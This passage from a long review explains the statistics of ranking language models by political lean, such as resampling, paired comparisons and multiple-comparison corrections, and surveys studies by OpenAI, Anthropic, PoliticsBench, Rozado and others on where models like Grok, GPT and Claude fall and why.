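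A fairer comparison would give the same current models both sets of issues, with each proposition in its original and reversed form, so that any tendency to argue for the given proposition cancels out. For the Swedish issues, the researchers could decide in advance to compare the left bloc with the right bloc, which needs one test instead of 28. If the models still leaned clearly toward the Democrats and toward neither Swedish bloc, the political explanation would be much more convincing.

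## Ranking models by political lean

A ranking of models by political score is usually less certain than the scores themselves. Suppose two models have average economic scores of -2.7 and -2.3. Errors of 0.3 points would leave both left of centre but could reverse their order. Longer rankings are more likely to contain a mistake. Eight models form seven neighbouring pairs, and if each pair independently had a 95% chance of being in the right order, the whole ranking would be right only about 70% of the time.

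Rankings can also show differences between models that have the same political lean. Suppose eight models all have a true score of -2.5, and each measured average has an independent standard error of 0.17. On average, the model measured furthest left will score -2.74 and the one furthest right -2.26. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) treats this as a winner's curse and proposes a correction to the scores.

### Resampling the ranking

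Researchers can test how secure a ranking is without collecting new answers. For the PCT's economic axis, the procedure is:

1. Draw 18 statements at random from the 18 economic ones, allowing repeats, and draw a set of prompts in the same way.
2. Recalculate every model's score from its answers to those statements under those prompts.
3. Rank the models from left to right.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
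5. Report the range of ranks that each model held in the middle 95% of rounds, and the share of rounds in which it was left of each other model.

If the prompts come in several languages, the researcher should draw whole languages, because runs in the same language aren't independent. The researcher must also use the same draw for every model in each round. Otherwise one model might get more of the statements that every model answers from the left, and the gap between the models would partly reflect the draw.

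*What Comes Next?* (2026) applies this method to 32 systems that continue stories in several media. The leading system beat the runner-up in 89% of 20,000 resampling rounds and came first in 88%. Its range of ranks was 1 to 2, and the runner-up's was 1 to 4. These percentages describe how often a result recurs under resampling, not the probability that one system really is better.

Neighbouring ranks are often insecure. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) compared 16 models on coding problems and could separate only three of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level. The top-ranked model came first in 57% of rounds.

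### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The two models at the start of this section, A at -2.7 and B at -2.3, show why shared prompts matter. These numbers are invented, and each average has a standard error of 0.17. The standard error of the gap between them is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' errors. If the researcher draws separate prompts for each model, r is zero. If both models get the same prompts, a wording that pushes A to the left will often push B to the left too, and much of the error cancels out.

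| Design | Standard error of the gap | Probability that A is further left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 0.24 | 95% |
| Same prompts, correlation 0.7 | 0.13 | 99.9% |
| Same prompts, correlation -0.3 | 0.27 | 93% |

(The probabilities assume normally distributed errors and no prior reason to expect any particular gap.)

A paired design, which uses the same prompts for each model, requires no extra data, but the researcher has to analyse the differences between the models rather than their separate intervals. With a correlation of 0.7, the 95% range for the gap between A and B is 0.14 to 0.66, which excludes zero even though the models' separate 95% ranges overlap (-3.03 to -2.37 for A and -2.63 to -1.97 for B).

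Pairing makes the comparison less certain if the same change moves the models in opposite directions, as the switch to Spanish did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A researcher therefore has to calculate the correlation from the data rather than assume it is positive.

The choice of what to resample can matter even more. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects and 100 prompt variants. When they treated every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation, each model got its own rank, and the ranking was similarly clear when they treated the prompts as the sample. But when they treated the subjects as the sample, the models' rank ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

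A political ranking could likewise stay the same across hundreds of rewordings and still depend on which statements were chosen, so the procedure above also resamples the statements.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight models form 28 pairs, and 24 models form 276. If all 24 had the same lean, about 14 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The Holm correction, which the Swedish team applied to pairs of parties, also works for pairs of models.

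In the worked example, the paired comparison has a p-value of about 0.0024, which is strong evidence if the researcher planned to compare only A and B. If it is the smallest p-value among 28 comparisons, it misses the limit of 0.0018, but if eight other pairs have already passed, the limit has risen to 0.0025 and it passes too. The correction matters most when someone picks the two most extreme models after seeing the results. In the example of eight identical models, the average gap between the two extremes was 0.48 points, more than the gap between A and B.

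Neuhof and Benjamini turn the corrected tests into a range of ranks. Counting from the left, the bounds for one of M models are

$$L = 1 + \#\{\text{models significantly further left}\}, \qquad U = M - \#\{\text{models significantly further right}\}$$

If two of eight models are significantly further left than A and three are significantly further right, A's rank from the left is between 3 and 5. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead widens the intervals for all the gaps between models at once and calls a pair "unresolved" if its interval still includes zero.

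A statistically significant gap can still be too small to notice. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest setting a margin in advance and testing whether the gap exceeds it. In the paired comparison, A is almost certainly further left than B, but the probability that the gap exceeds a margin of 0.3 points is only about 78%.

### Tracking AI's daily scores

Maxim Lott, a television producer, built Tracking AI, a website that gives the PCT to chatbots every day and shows the daily results and moving averages. The prompt lists the four options, starting with "strongly disagree", and invites a justification of two to five sentences. If a model refuses, the site repeats the prompt up to ten times. If the model still refuses, the site marks the refusal and scores the model's most recent answer instead.

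A moving average smooths out chance differences between days but not the effect of the fixed wording. Because of the rule on refusals, a model's score can also still include an answer from before its update.

In 2023 Lott described every major model as economically left-wing and relatively libertarian, with Claude among the most moderate and Google's Bard among the furthest left. Models from the same company can also score very differently, so a single release can make a ranking of companies out of date. In a comment on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, one reader reports that GPT-5.6 scores furthest left on both PCT axes, while GPT-4o is one of the most moderate models.

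### What the developers measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the four models under test, graded the answers from 0 to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
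- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The worst-case scores were 0.138 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. A higher score means more bias of any kind, so the scores don't show how the models rank from left to right. They also don't show how OpenAI's models compare with other companies' models, because OpenAI tested only its own.

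OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If one response in 100 were about politics (an invented figure), up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) does compare companies. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each asking for help from opposing political perspectives, and measured whether the two replies were equally helpful. The models ran under different conditions:

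| Model | Even-handedness | Developer's system prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes | – |

Anthropic considers the top four similar, and a rough calculation supports this. If the pairs were independent and each either passed or failed, the one-point gap between Gemini and Grok would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. But the pairs cover only 150 topics, with nine kinds of task for each. If a model did equally well on all nine tasks within a topic, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. Anthropic also says that results may vary between runs by somewhat more than its published confidence intervals.

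Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, so one of the six models was again grading its own. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed on 92% of pairs. The two graders' even-handedness scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86, but this is limited evidence for the ranking. Llama scored more than 20 points below every other model, and if both graders put it far behind, the correlation could be high even if they disagreed about the order of the other five.

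A correction to another part of the results shows how easily models with similar scores can change rank. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28% of responses, which put it behind Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%). The corrected figure, 35%, puts it just ahead of both.

None of this measures lean directly, because a model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still favour the tax whenever a user asked for its opinion.

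### Letting Americans judge

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used human graders instead of models. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked Americans to compare them head-to-head without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. Respondents perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning.

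When the researchers combined each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's, according to Harrison. xAI's had the second strongest, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. A neutral average can still include slanted answers. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that people saw no slant in Gemini 2.5's answers on 21 topics, a left-wing slant on six and a right-wing slant on three.

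The head-to-head format is a paired design, which makes the comparisons more precise. The large number of evaluations helps less than it seems to, because they cover only 720 combinations of 24 models and 30 topics, at an average of about 250 evaluations each. With more respondents, the estimates of how slanted those answers seem would be more precise, but they would show little about other topics.

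Perceived slant also differs from an answer's position on a fixed scale. Hall acknowledges that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted. But the study measures perceived slant, which the developers' tests may miss. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that models' ratings of political bias often differ from Americans' ratings.

### PoliticsBench and its two orders

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models on 20 role-play scenarios, such as a city installing AI cameras. Each scenario has four stages that increasingly press the model to take a side. Three judge models rated the replies on ten traits, including egalitarianism and deference to authority. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a score from -100 (right) to +100 (left), so positive scores are left-wing, unlike on the PCT. Two of the judges, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the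 models tested.

Khetan and Khetan publish two sets of overall averages, one with standard deviations across the scenarios and one alongside the trait scores:

| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Average listed with traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.6 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek | 37.3 | 25.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT | 29.1 | 8.1 | 24.5 |
| Gemini | 28.4 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen, tuned | 26.1 | 17.0 | 25.2 |
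| Qwen, base | 25.7 | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Claude | 24.8 | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Grok | -7.8 | 30.8 | -17.8 |

Claude is the least left-wing of the seven left-leaning models in one column and the most left-wing in the other. Of the 21 possible pairs of these models, 13 swap order between the columns.

Grok's place at the right end is much more secure. Dividing the standard deviations by the square root of 20 gives the standard errors, and every gap between Grok and another model is at least 4.3 times its standard error. All seven of these gaps would remain significant after a Holm correction for 28 comparisons, even in unpaired tests, but none of the gaps among the other models would.

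Grok's position relative to the centre is less certain. Its average has a 95% range of about -22 to +7, so Khetan and Khetan report no significant lean. But zero may not be neutral on this scale. As a check, they gave the judges one deliberately balanced reply, which scored +15.5. Relative to that score, Grok is clearly on the right and the other models are only 9 to 23 points to the left. A single reply is weak evidence of where the centre is.

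### Where Grok belongs

Other tests put Grok in very different places. In *New results of state-of-the-art LLMs*, Rozado averaged results from four political questionnaires and found Grok 3 closest to the centre. In a rerun of the Stanford study with models available by late summer 2025, people rated Grok the most left-leaning. The Brookings Institution's *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok had moved right on the PCT since earlier testing, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz.

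| Test | Version | Grok's result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado, four questionnaires | Grok 3 | Closest to the centre |
| Stanford, May 2025 | xAI's models combined | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Stanford, late summer 2025 | Grok | Most left-leaning |
| Brookings, PCT | Grok in autumn 2025 | Further right than before |
| Brookings, Pew quiz | Grok in autumn 2025 | Left of centre |
| Anthropic | Grok 4 | Second most even-handed of six |
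| PoliticsBench | Grok 4.1 | Furthest right of eight |

Changes between versions explain some of this. Brookings cites a New York Times analysis that found Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions between its May and July 2025 releases. But version changes are unlikely to explain why Grok performed differently on the two quizzes in Brookings' own study.

The interface could also affect the results. Khetan and Khetan quote a system prompt from xAI that lets Grok ignore a user's restrictions when a political question forces a certain format. A forced-choice quiz in the Grok app may therefore conflict with the model's instructions, while a test through a developer interface may not include those instructions. Brookings used the consumer chatbots, Anthropic included Grok's system prompt, and Khetan and Khetan used OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies'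 models.

Tests that define bias differently can reverse a ranking even when they use the same model versions. The company Vetto tested whether models stayed neutral in conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. The Decoder reported that the same version of Gemini was the most balanced in the Washington Post's test of short answers. Vetto used 54 scenarios, so the 42-point gap between Grok and Gemini is too large to be sampling error. The rankings probably differ because mentioning both sides in one answer and staying neutral under pressure are different abilities.

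Grok may differ from other models mainly in how firmly it takes a side. It had the highest scores for moral certainty and commitment in PoliticsBench, and its political score varied more between scenarios than any other model's. It also had the most one-sided majorities in the Swedish study. A model that commits strongly could look left-wing on one set of questions and right-wing on another. Grok was to the right of the other models tested in both PoliticsBench and the midterm picks, but the Stanford results don't fit this pattern.

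### Should anyone publish a simple ranking?

Lott argues that public scores let users switch to less biased models or to ones closer to their own views. Developers can also use the scores to detect when a model drifts. A user choosing between two chatbots can understand a ranked list but may never read a table of intervals.

Hall also favours outside tests because the public is unlikely to trust companies to grade themselves. Brookings says OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations are not transparent enough and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can apply. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, since Anthropic published its dataset and grading instructions.

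A simple ranking gives every step the same weight, but on Anthropic's test, first and second place are one point apart, while fifth and sixth are 23 points apart. A model can also drop in rank without changing, when a competitor releases a new model. And a well-known ranking gives companies a reason to train for that test, which could improve a model's rank without changing how it answers ordinary users.

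A short list can still show some of the uncertainty. The organisers of a 2026 contest on detecting errors in AI image descriptions printed each entry's probability of outranking the next one. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), they warn that the leaderboard alone can suggest finer distinctions than the data support. *SOTA or Luck?* groups models into tiers so that the rank ranges of all models in a tier share at least one rank. For PoliticsBench, a list based on the corrected comparisons would have two tiers, with Grok on the right and the other seven models on the left.

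## Tendencies that recur across studies

Researchers can discard every answer that changes when the question is reworded, or keep all the answers and average them. A political lean that remains after either step is less likely to come from one particular wording, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 statements consistently, 28 of them from the left, and splits evenly between left and right on the other 60. Its answers are 70% left-wing if the unstable ones are discarded and 58% left-wing if all of them are averaged.

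### Keeping only the stable answers

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used the first method on six models that are now old. It tested 239 statements, in English translation, from voting advice applications in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation, and a reversal that avoided the word "not". The team combined each version with six instructions, each with the answer labels in two orders, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt.

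A model's answer to a statement counted only if it passed five tests:

- the 30 answers to one prompt clearly favoured one side
- the paraphrases got the same answer
- the negation got the opposite answer
- the reversal without "not" got the opposite answer
- swapping the order of the labels changed nothing

The first test required about 22 of the 30 answers to agree, which would happen less than 2% of the time if a model answered at random.

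The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how closely answers to different versions matched. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when two versions tend to get opposite answers, as they should after a reversal. Six students answered a sample of 50 statements for comparison.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Reversal without "not" | Same answer under all six instructions |
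|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | -0.10 | -0.12 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | -0.11 | -0.17 | 36% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | -0.27 | -0.33 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | -0.36 | -0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | -0.30 | -0.25 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | -0.36 | -0.34 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | -0.69 | -0.65 | – |

Larger models were generally more reliable. Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases but scored only about half as high as they did on reversals. The two smallest models did no better than random answers on negations and reversals.

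Among the answers that passed every test, all six models matched left-wing parties more often than right-wing ones. A tendency to agree with statements could have caused this, because the left-wing and centrist parties agreed with more of them than the right-wing parties did. Ceron, Falk and colleagues therefore looked separately at the statements that the models rejected, and found the same lean. For Llama 2 70B, the match on these statements was 10% with left-wing parties, 5% with centrist ones and 2.5% with right-wing ones. Still, the researchers think only the two largest models support a reliable claim of a left-wing lean, because the smaller ones had too few stable answers.

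The lean was also uneven across policy areas:

| Policy area | Stance of the four larger models |
|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | Clear support |
| Liberal society | Clear support |
| More environmental protection | Moderate to clear support |
| Law and order | Support from three; too few stable answers from Flan-T5 |
| Free-market economic policy | Moderate support |
| Restrictive public finances | Moderate support |
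| Open foreign policy | No clear stance, except support from Flan-T5 |
| Restrictive migration policy | No clear stance |

The first three positions are typical of the left and the next three of the right. Ceron, Falk and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview. A single left-right score therefore hides the positions on which these models sided with the right. Holding both kinds of position doesn't mean the models were confused, since many voters also want both more welfare spending and tougher policing.

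### Why larger models can look further left

Debevc and colleagues averaged their answers instead of discarding any. The table below shows the share of each model's most probable answers that pointed left or libertarian, where 0.50 is chance. The last two columns concern social answers when the model was told to be a left-libertarian. The final column is the model's default distance from 0.50 divided by its distance under that instruction.

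| Model | Economic, pointing left | Social, pointing libertarian | Social, when told to be left-libertarian | Default lean relative to instructed lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 45% |
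| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 44% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 49% |

The default lean grows with model size on both axes in both families, but about five of the largest Gemma model's 18 economic answers still lean right.

Part of this growth may come from larger models answering less randomly. Suppose a model responds to the content of a share g of the statements and answers the rest at random. If a share L of its content-based answers point left, the overall share is

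$$d = 0.5 + g\,(L - 0.5)$$

With L at 0.70, a model that responds to 30% of the statements scores 0.56, and one that responds to all of them scores 0.70. These scores are close to the economic results for Gemma 3 4B and 27B, even though the two models in this example have the same political leaning.

The last column of the table is a rough test of this explanation. Small models barely moved even when told which side to take, so their weak default lean could reflect a weak response to the statements. The ratio of the default lean to the shift caused by the instruction shows no clear trend with size. On the economic axis, the same ratio is higher for the smallest of these seven models than for the largest. The test isn't conclusive, because large models may also be better at playing a role, which would hide a real increase in their default lean.

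The same problem affects *Large Means Left*, in which Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models the Wahl-O-Mat statements from Germany's 2025 election and placed each model on a scale from the centre (0%) to the far left of parliament (100%). Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and larger ones 22%. A model that answered at random would match every party about equally and score near zero, so larger models could score further left only because they answer more consistently. Faulborn and colleagues, who counterbalanced left-wing and right-wing statements, found that size made little difference among tuned models.

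### Base models and the data behind them

Researchers have long asked whether models have this lean before developers tune them as assistants. The five base models in Rozado's 2024 study scored near the centre, but so did a simulated respondent that picked answers at random. The software that classified the replies found no usable answer in 42% of those from base models, compared with 11% for chat models. The labels it did assign matched Rozado's own only 56% of the time for base models and 93% for chat models. Ceron, Falk and colleagues also tested base models and got no reliable answers.

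A year later, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, added three methods that use longer texts instead of questionnaires:

- comparing models' vocabulary with two-word phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use disproportionately, such as "gun violence" and "southern border"
- having GPT-4o mini label models' policy recommendations for the US as left-wing, centrist or right-wing
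- having it label the tone of texts about 290 politicians, judges and journalists

Chat models leaned left by all three methods, and base models leaned the same way but much less. On questionnaires, the base models were again near the centre, though Rozado suggests that their incoherent answers may have hidden a small lean. He checked the vocabulary method by applying it to 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of their slant. He also notes that some Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make ordinary text look slightly Democratic.

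The newest evidence comes from training texts. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
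| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, first tuning stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, second tuning stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in its validation tests, so the true imbalance could be larger.

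The team then compared the stances in the data with those in the models' answers to the same 239 statements. Across eight policy areas, the correlation was 0.88, and it was already strong in most of the base models. This supports a possibility Rozado left open in 2024, that the lean comes from the pre-training texts and becomes measurable only once tuning makes a model answer coherently. The evidence is still limited, because with eight data points the correlation has a 95% range of roughly 0.46 to 0.98, and it doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers.

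Rozado also suggested that ChatGPT's lean might have spread to other models whose developers used its answers as tuning data. That may have happened, but it can't explain the imbalance in Pythia's pre-training data, which predates ChatGPT.

Tuning can also override what a model learned earlier. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the July 2026 study that gave GPT-4.1 right-wing economics lessons, also trained it on 100 answers that favoured country music. The training data mentioned no parties, politicians or policies. The model's PCT score moved from deep in the left-libertarian quadrant to (+3.38, +6.10), in the authoritarian-right quadrant. Even 200 deliberately balanced answers about economics moved its economic score from -8.38 to -3.50. These experiments show that a small amount of tuning data can change a model's political lean, but they don't show that developers' tuning created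 the lean that models usually have.

### Does training for truth push models left?

Another explanation is that developers train models to be accurate, and accuracy favours the left on some issues. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which score answers so that developers can tune a chatbot toward higher-scoring ones. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences, all gave the left-wing statements higher average scores.

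The team then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of Pythia and four datasets (two of general facts, one of science questions and one of common misconceptions). They removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the model still preferred the left-wing statements on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

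Left-wing statements might have scored higher because their style resembled that of the true statements. To check, the team trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets but no clear relationship on the others, so style probably isn't the main cause.

The results by topic are harder to reconcile with the idea that facts favour the left. Each gap below is the study's overall effect plus its effect for that topic, and negative numbers mean a preference for the left-wing statement. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

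| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | -1.37 | -0.07 |
| Labour unions | -0.67 | -0.23 |
| Death penalty | -0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Climate change ranked sixth of 15 topics by the size of the gap in the last column, far behind labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. If the models had learned that the evidence supports left-wing positions, climate change should have shown one of the largest gaps.

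Later data on training texts suggest a simpler explanation. Pythia's pre-training set had about 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, so the model may have leaned left before the truth training. Repeating the experiment with the labels swapped, so that the model learns to prefer false statements, would help to test this. If learning the truth causes the lean, the swap should reverse it. GPT-3.5 could also have written more convincing left-wing statements than right-wing ones, which would affect every reward model in the study.

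### Where models agree, and the exceptions

Other studies found similar support for welfare, social liberalism and environmental protection. Both sets of reward models preferred left-wing statements on climate change and renewable energy, and the IssueBench models supported same-sex marriage almost unanimously. The clearest counterexample is taxation, on which both sets of reward models slightly preferred the right-wing statements. The older models had no consistent position on migration.

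Models can agree without sharing a left-wing lean. In Alali and colleagues' study of 24 mostly international issues, the detailed results show all nine models on the same side of 11 issues, although the summary gives the number as eight. All nine supported equal rights for women and sided with Ukraine against Russia, positions that people on both the left and the right hold. They also all called American foreign policy imperialist, which is a more left-wing view, and all endorsed promoting democracy abroad. The closest split was over whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, with five models answering yes and four answering no.

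Chinese politics is the most consistent exception. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five China questions, including the treatment of minorities and the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Six of the other eight models opposed it on all five. Gemini supported China only on its rule over Tibet, and Mistral supported it on Tibet and on building artificial islands. Chinese models also wrote more favourably about China in IssueBench and in Lim and Röttger's study.

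The exception doesn't seem to extend to ordinary left-right questions. Alibaba's Qwen models lean left about as much as Google's Gemma models in the table above. Exler and colleagues also found no effect of Chinese origin, but this is weak evidence because they compared DeepSeek R1 with S1, which American researchers made by further training a Qwen model.

Grok is a less stable exception. An early version leaned moderately left in Rozado's 2025 ranking, where it was the second least biased of 20 chat models. In the role-play scenarios of Khetan and Khetan, a later version was the only model to move right as the pressure to take sides increased, by 8.4 points on a 200-point scale. But Grok's answers can also be more stable than other models'. Alali and colleagues found that Grok 3 mini changed sides on five of 24 issues when the researchers changed the language, framing or arguments, the fewest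 of any model, compared with 19 for Mistral.

### Many studies, few independent tests

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the "sheer number of papers" reporting a left-wing bias shows convincingly that it exists. But some of these studies use the same test, which makes their number weaker evidence. *The Hidden Bias* (2025), for example, found that all its models were left-libertarian on the Political Compass Test (PCT) and took this as support for earlier findings, several of which also came from the PCT. If the test makes models look more libertarian than they are, repeating it will reproduce the error.

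A standard formula shows how much shared errors can matter. If k studies have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent studies. With 30 studies and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even at 0.2, it is only between four and five.

The studies overlap in more than their use of the PCT. The early ones also shared a model, GPT-3.5. Both studies led by Ceron use the 239 European statements, as do those of Weeber and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. Language models label the answers in much of this research, so a slant shared by the labelling models could affect many results. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) says that earlier work has focused largely on the United States.

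A stronger test gives the same model questionnaires that have no statements in common and are scored differently. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* did this with its untuned baseline, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, so the scores don't describe OpenAI's current models.

| Questionnaire | Result for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| PCT | -8.38 economic, -8.10 social |
| Wahl-O-Mat, 2021 election | Greens 86%, Left Party 83%, Social Democrats 72%, Free Democrats 49%, Christian Democrats 37%, AfD 24% |
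| 1,506 questions from US opinion surveys | Similarity of 0.709 to Democrats and 0.662 to Republicans |

All three put the model on the left, but they differ widely in how far left they place it. The PCT places it near the edge of the scale, while on the American surveys its answers are only slightly closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The German parties rank in the same order that Hartmann and colleagues got from ChatGPT in January 2023, except that the Free Democrats and the Christian Democrats tied then. This is evidence that the leftward lean has persisted, though both results come from the same statements and from models by the same developer.

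Newer statements gave a similar result. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election and found that, averaged across three models, the match was 79% with the Greens and about 76% each with the Social Democrats and the Left Party. The order of those parties is less certain, because their averages were only about three points apart and GPT-4o's match with the Left Party had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over five runs.

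The objection therefore weakens the evidence for the size of the lean more than the evidence for its direction. German voting questionnaires don't use American categories or the PCT's weights, and they still place most models nearer to the left. Rozado's vocabulary test doesn't use a questionnaire or need a language model to label the answers, though it does depend on American parties. The Swedish election study found no clear preference for any party, so the result may not hold in every country.

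If 24 chatbots lean left because their developers trained them on similar web pages, the 24 results provide little more evidence about the cause of the lean than a single model would. The similarity doesn't make the measurements wrong, since users of all 24 will still encounter the lean.
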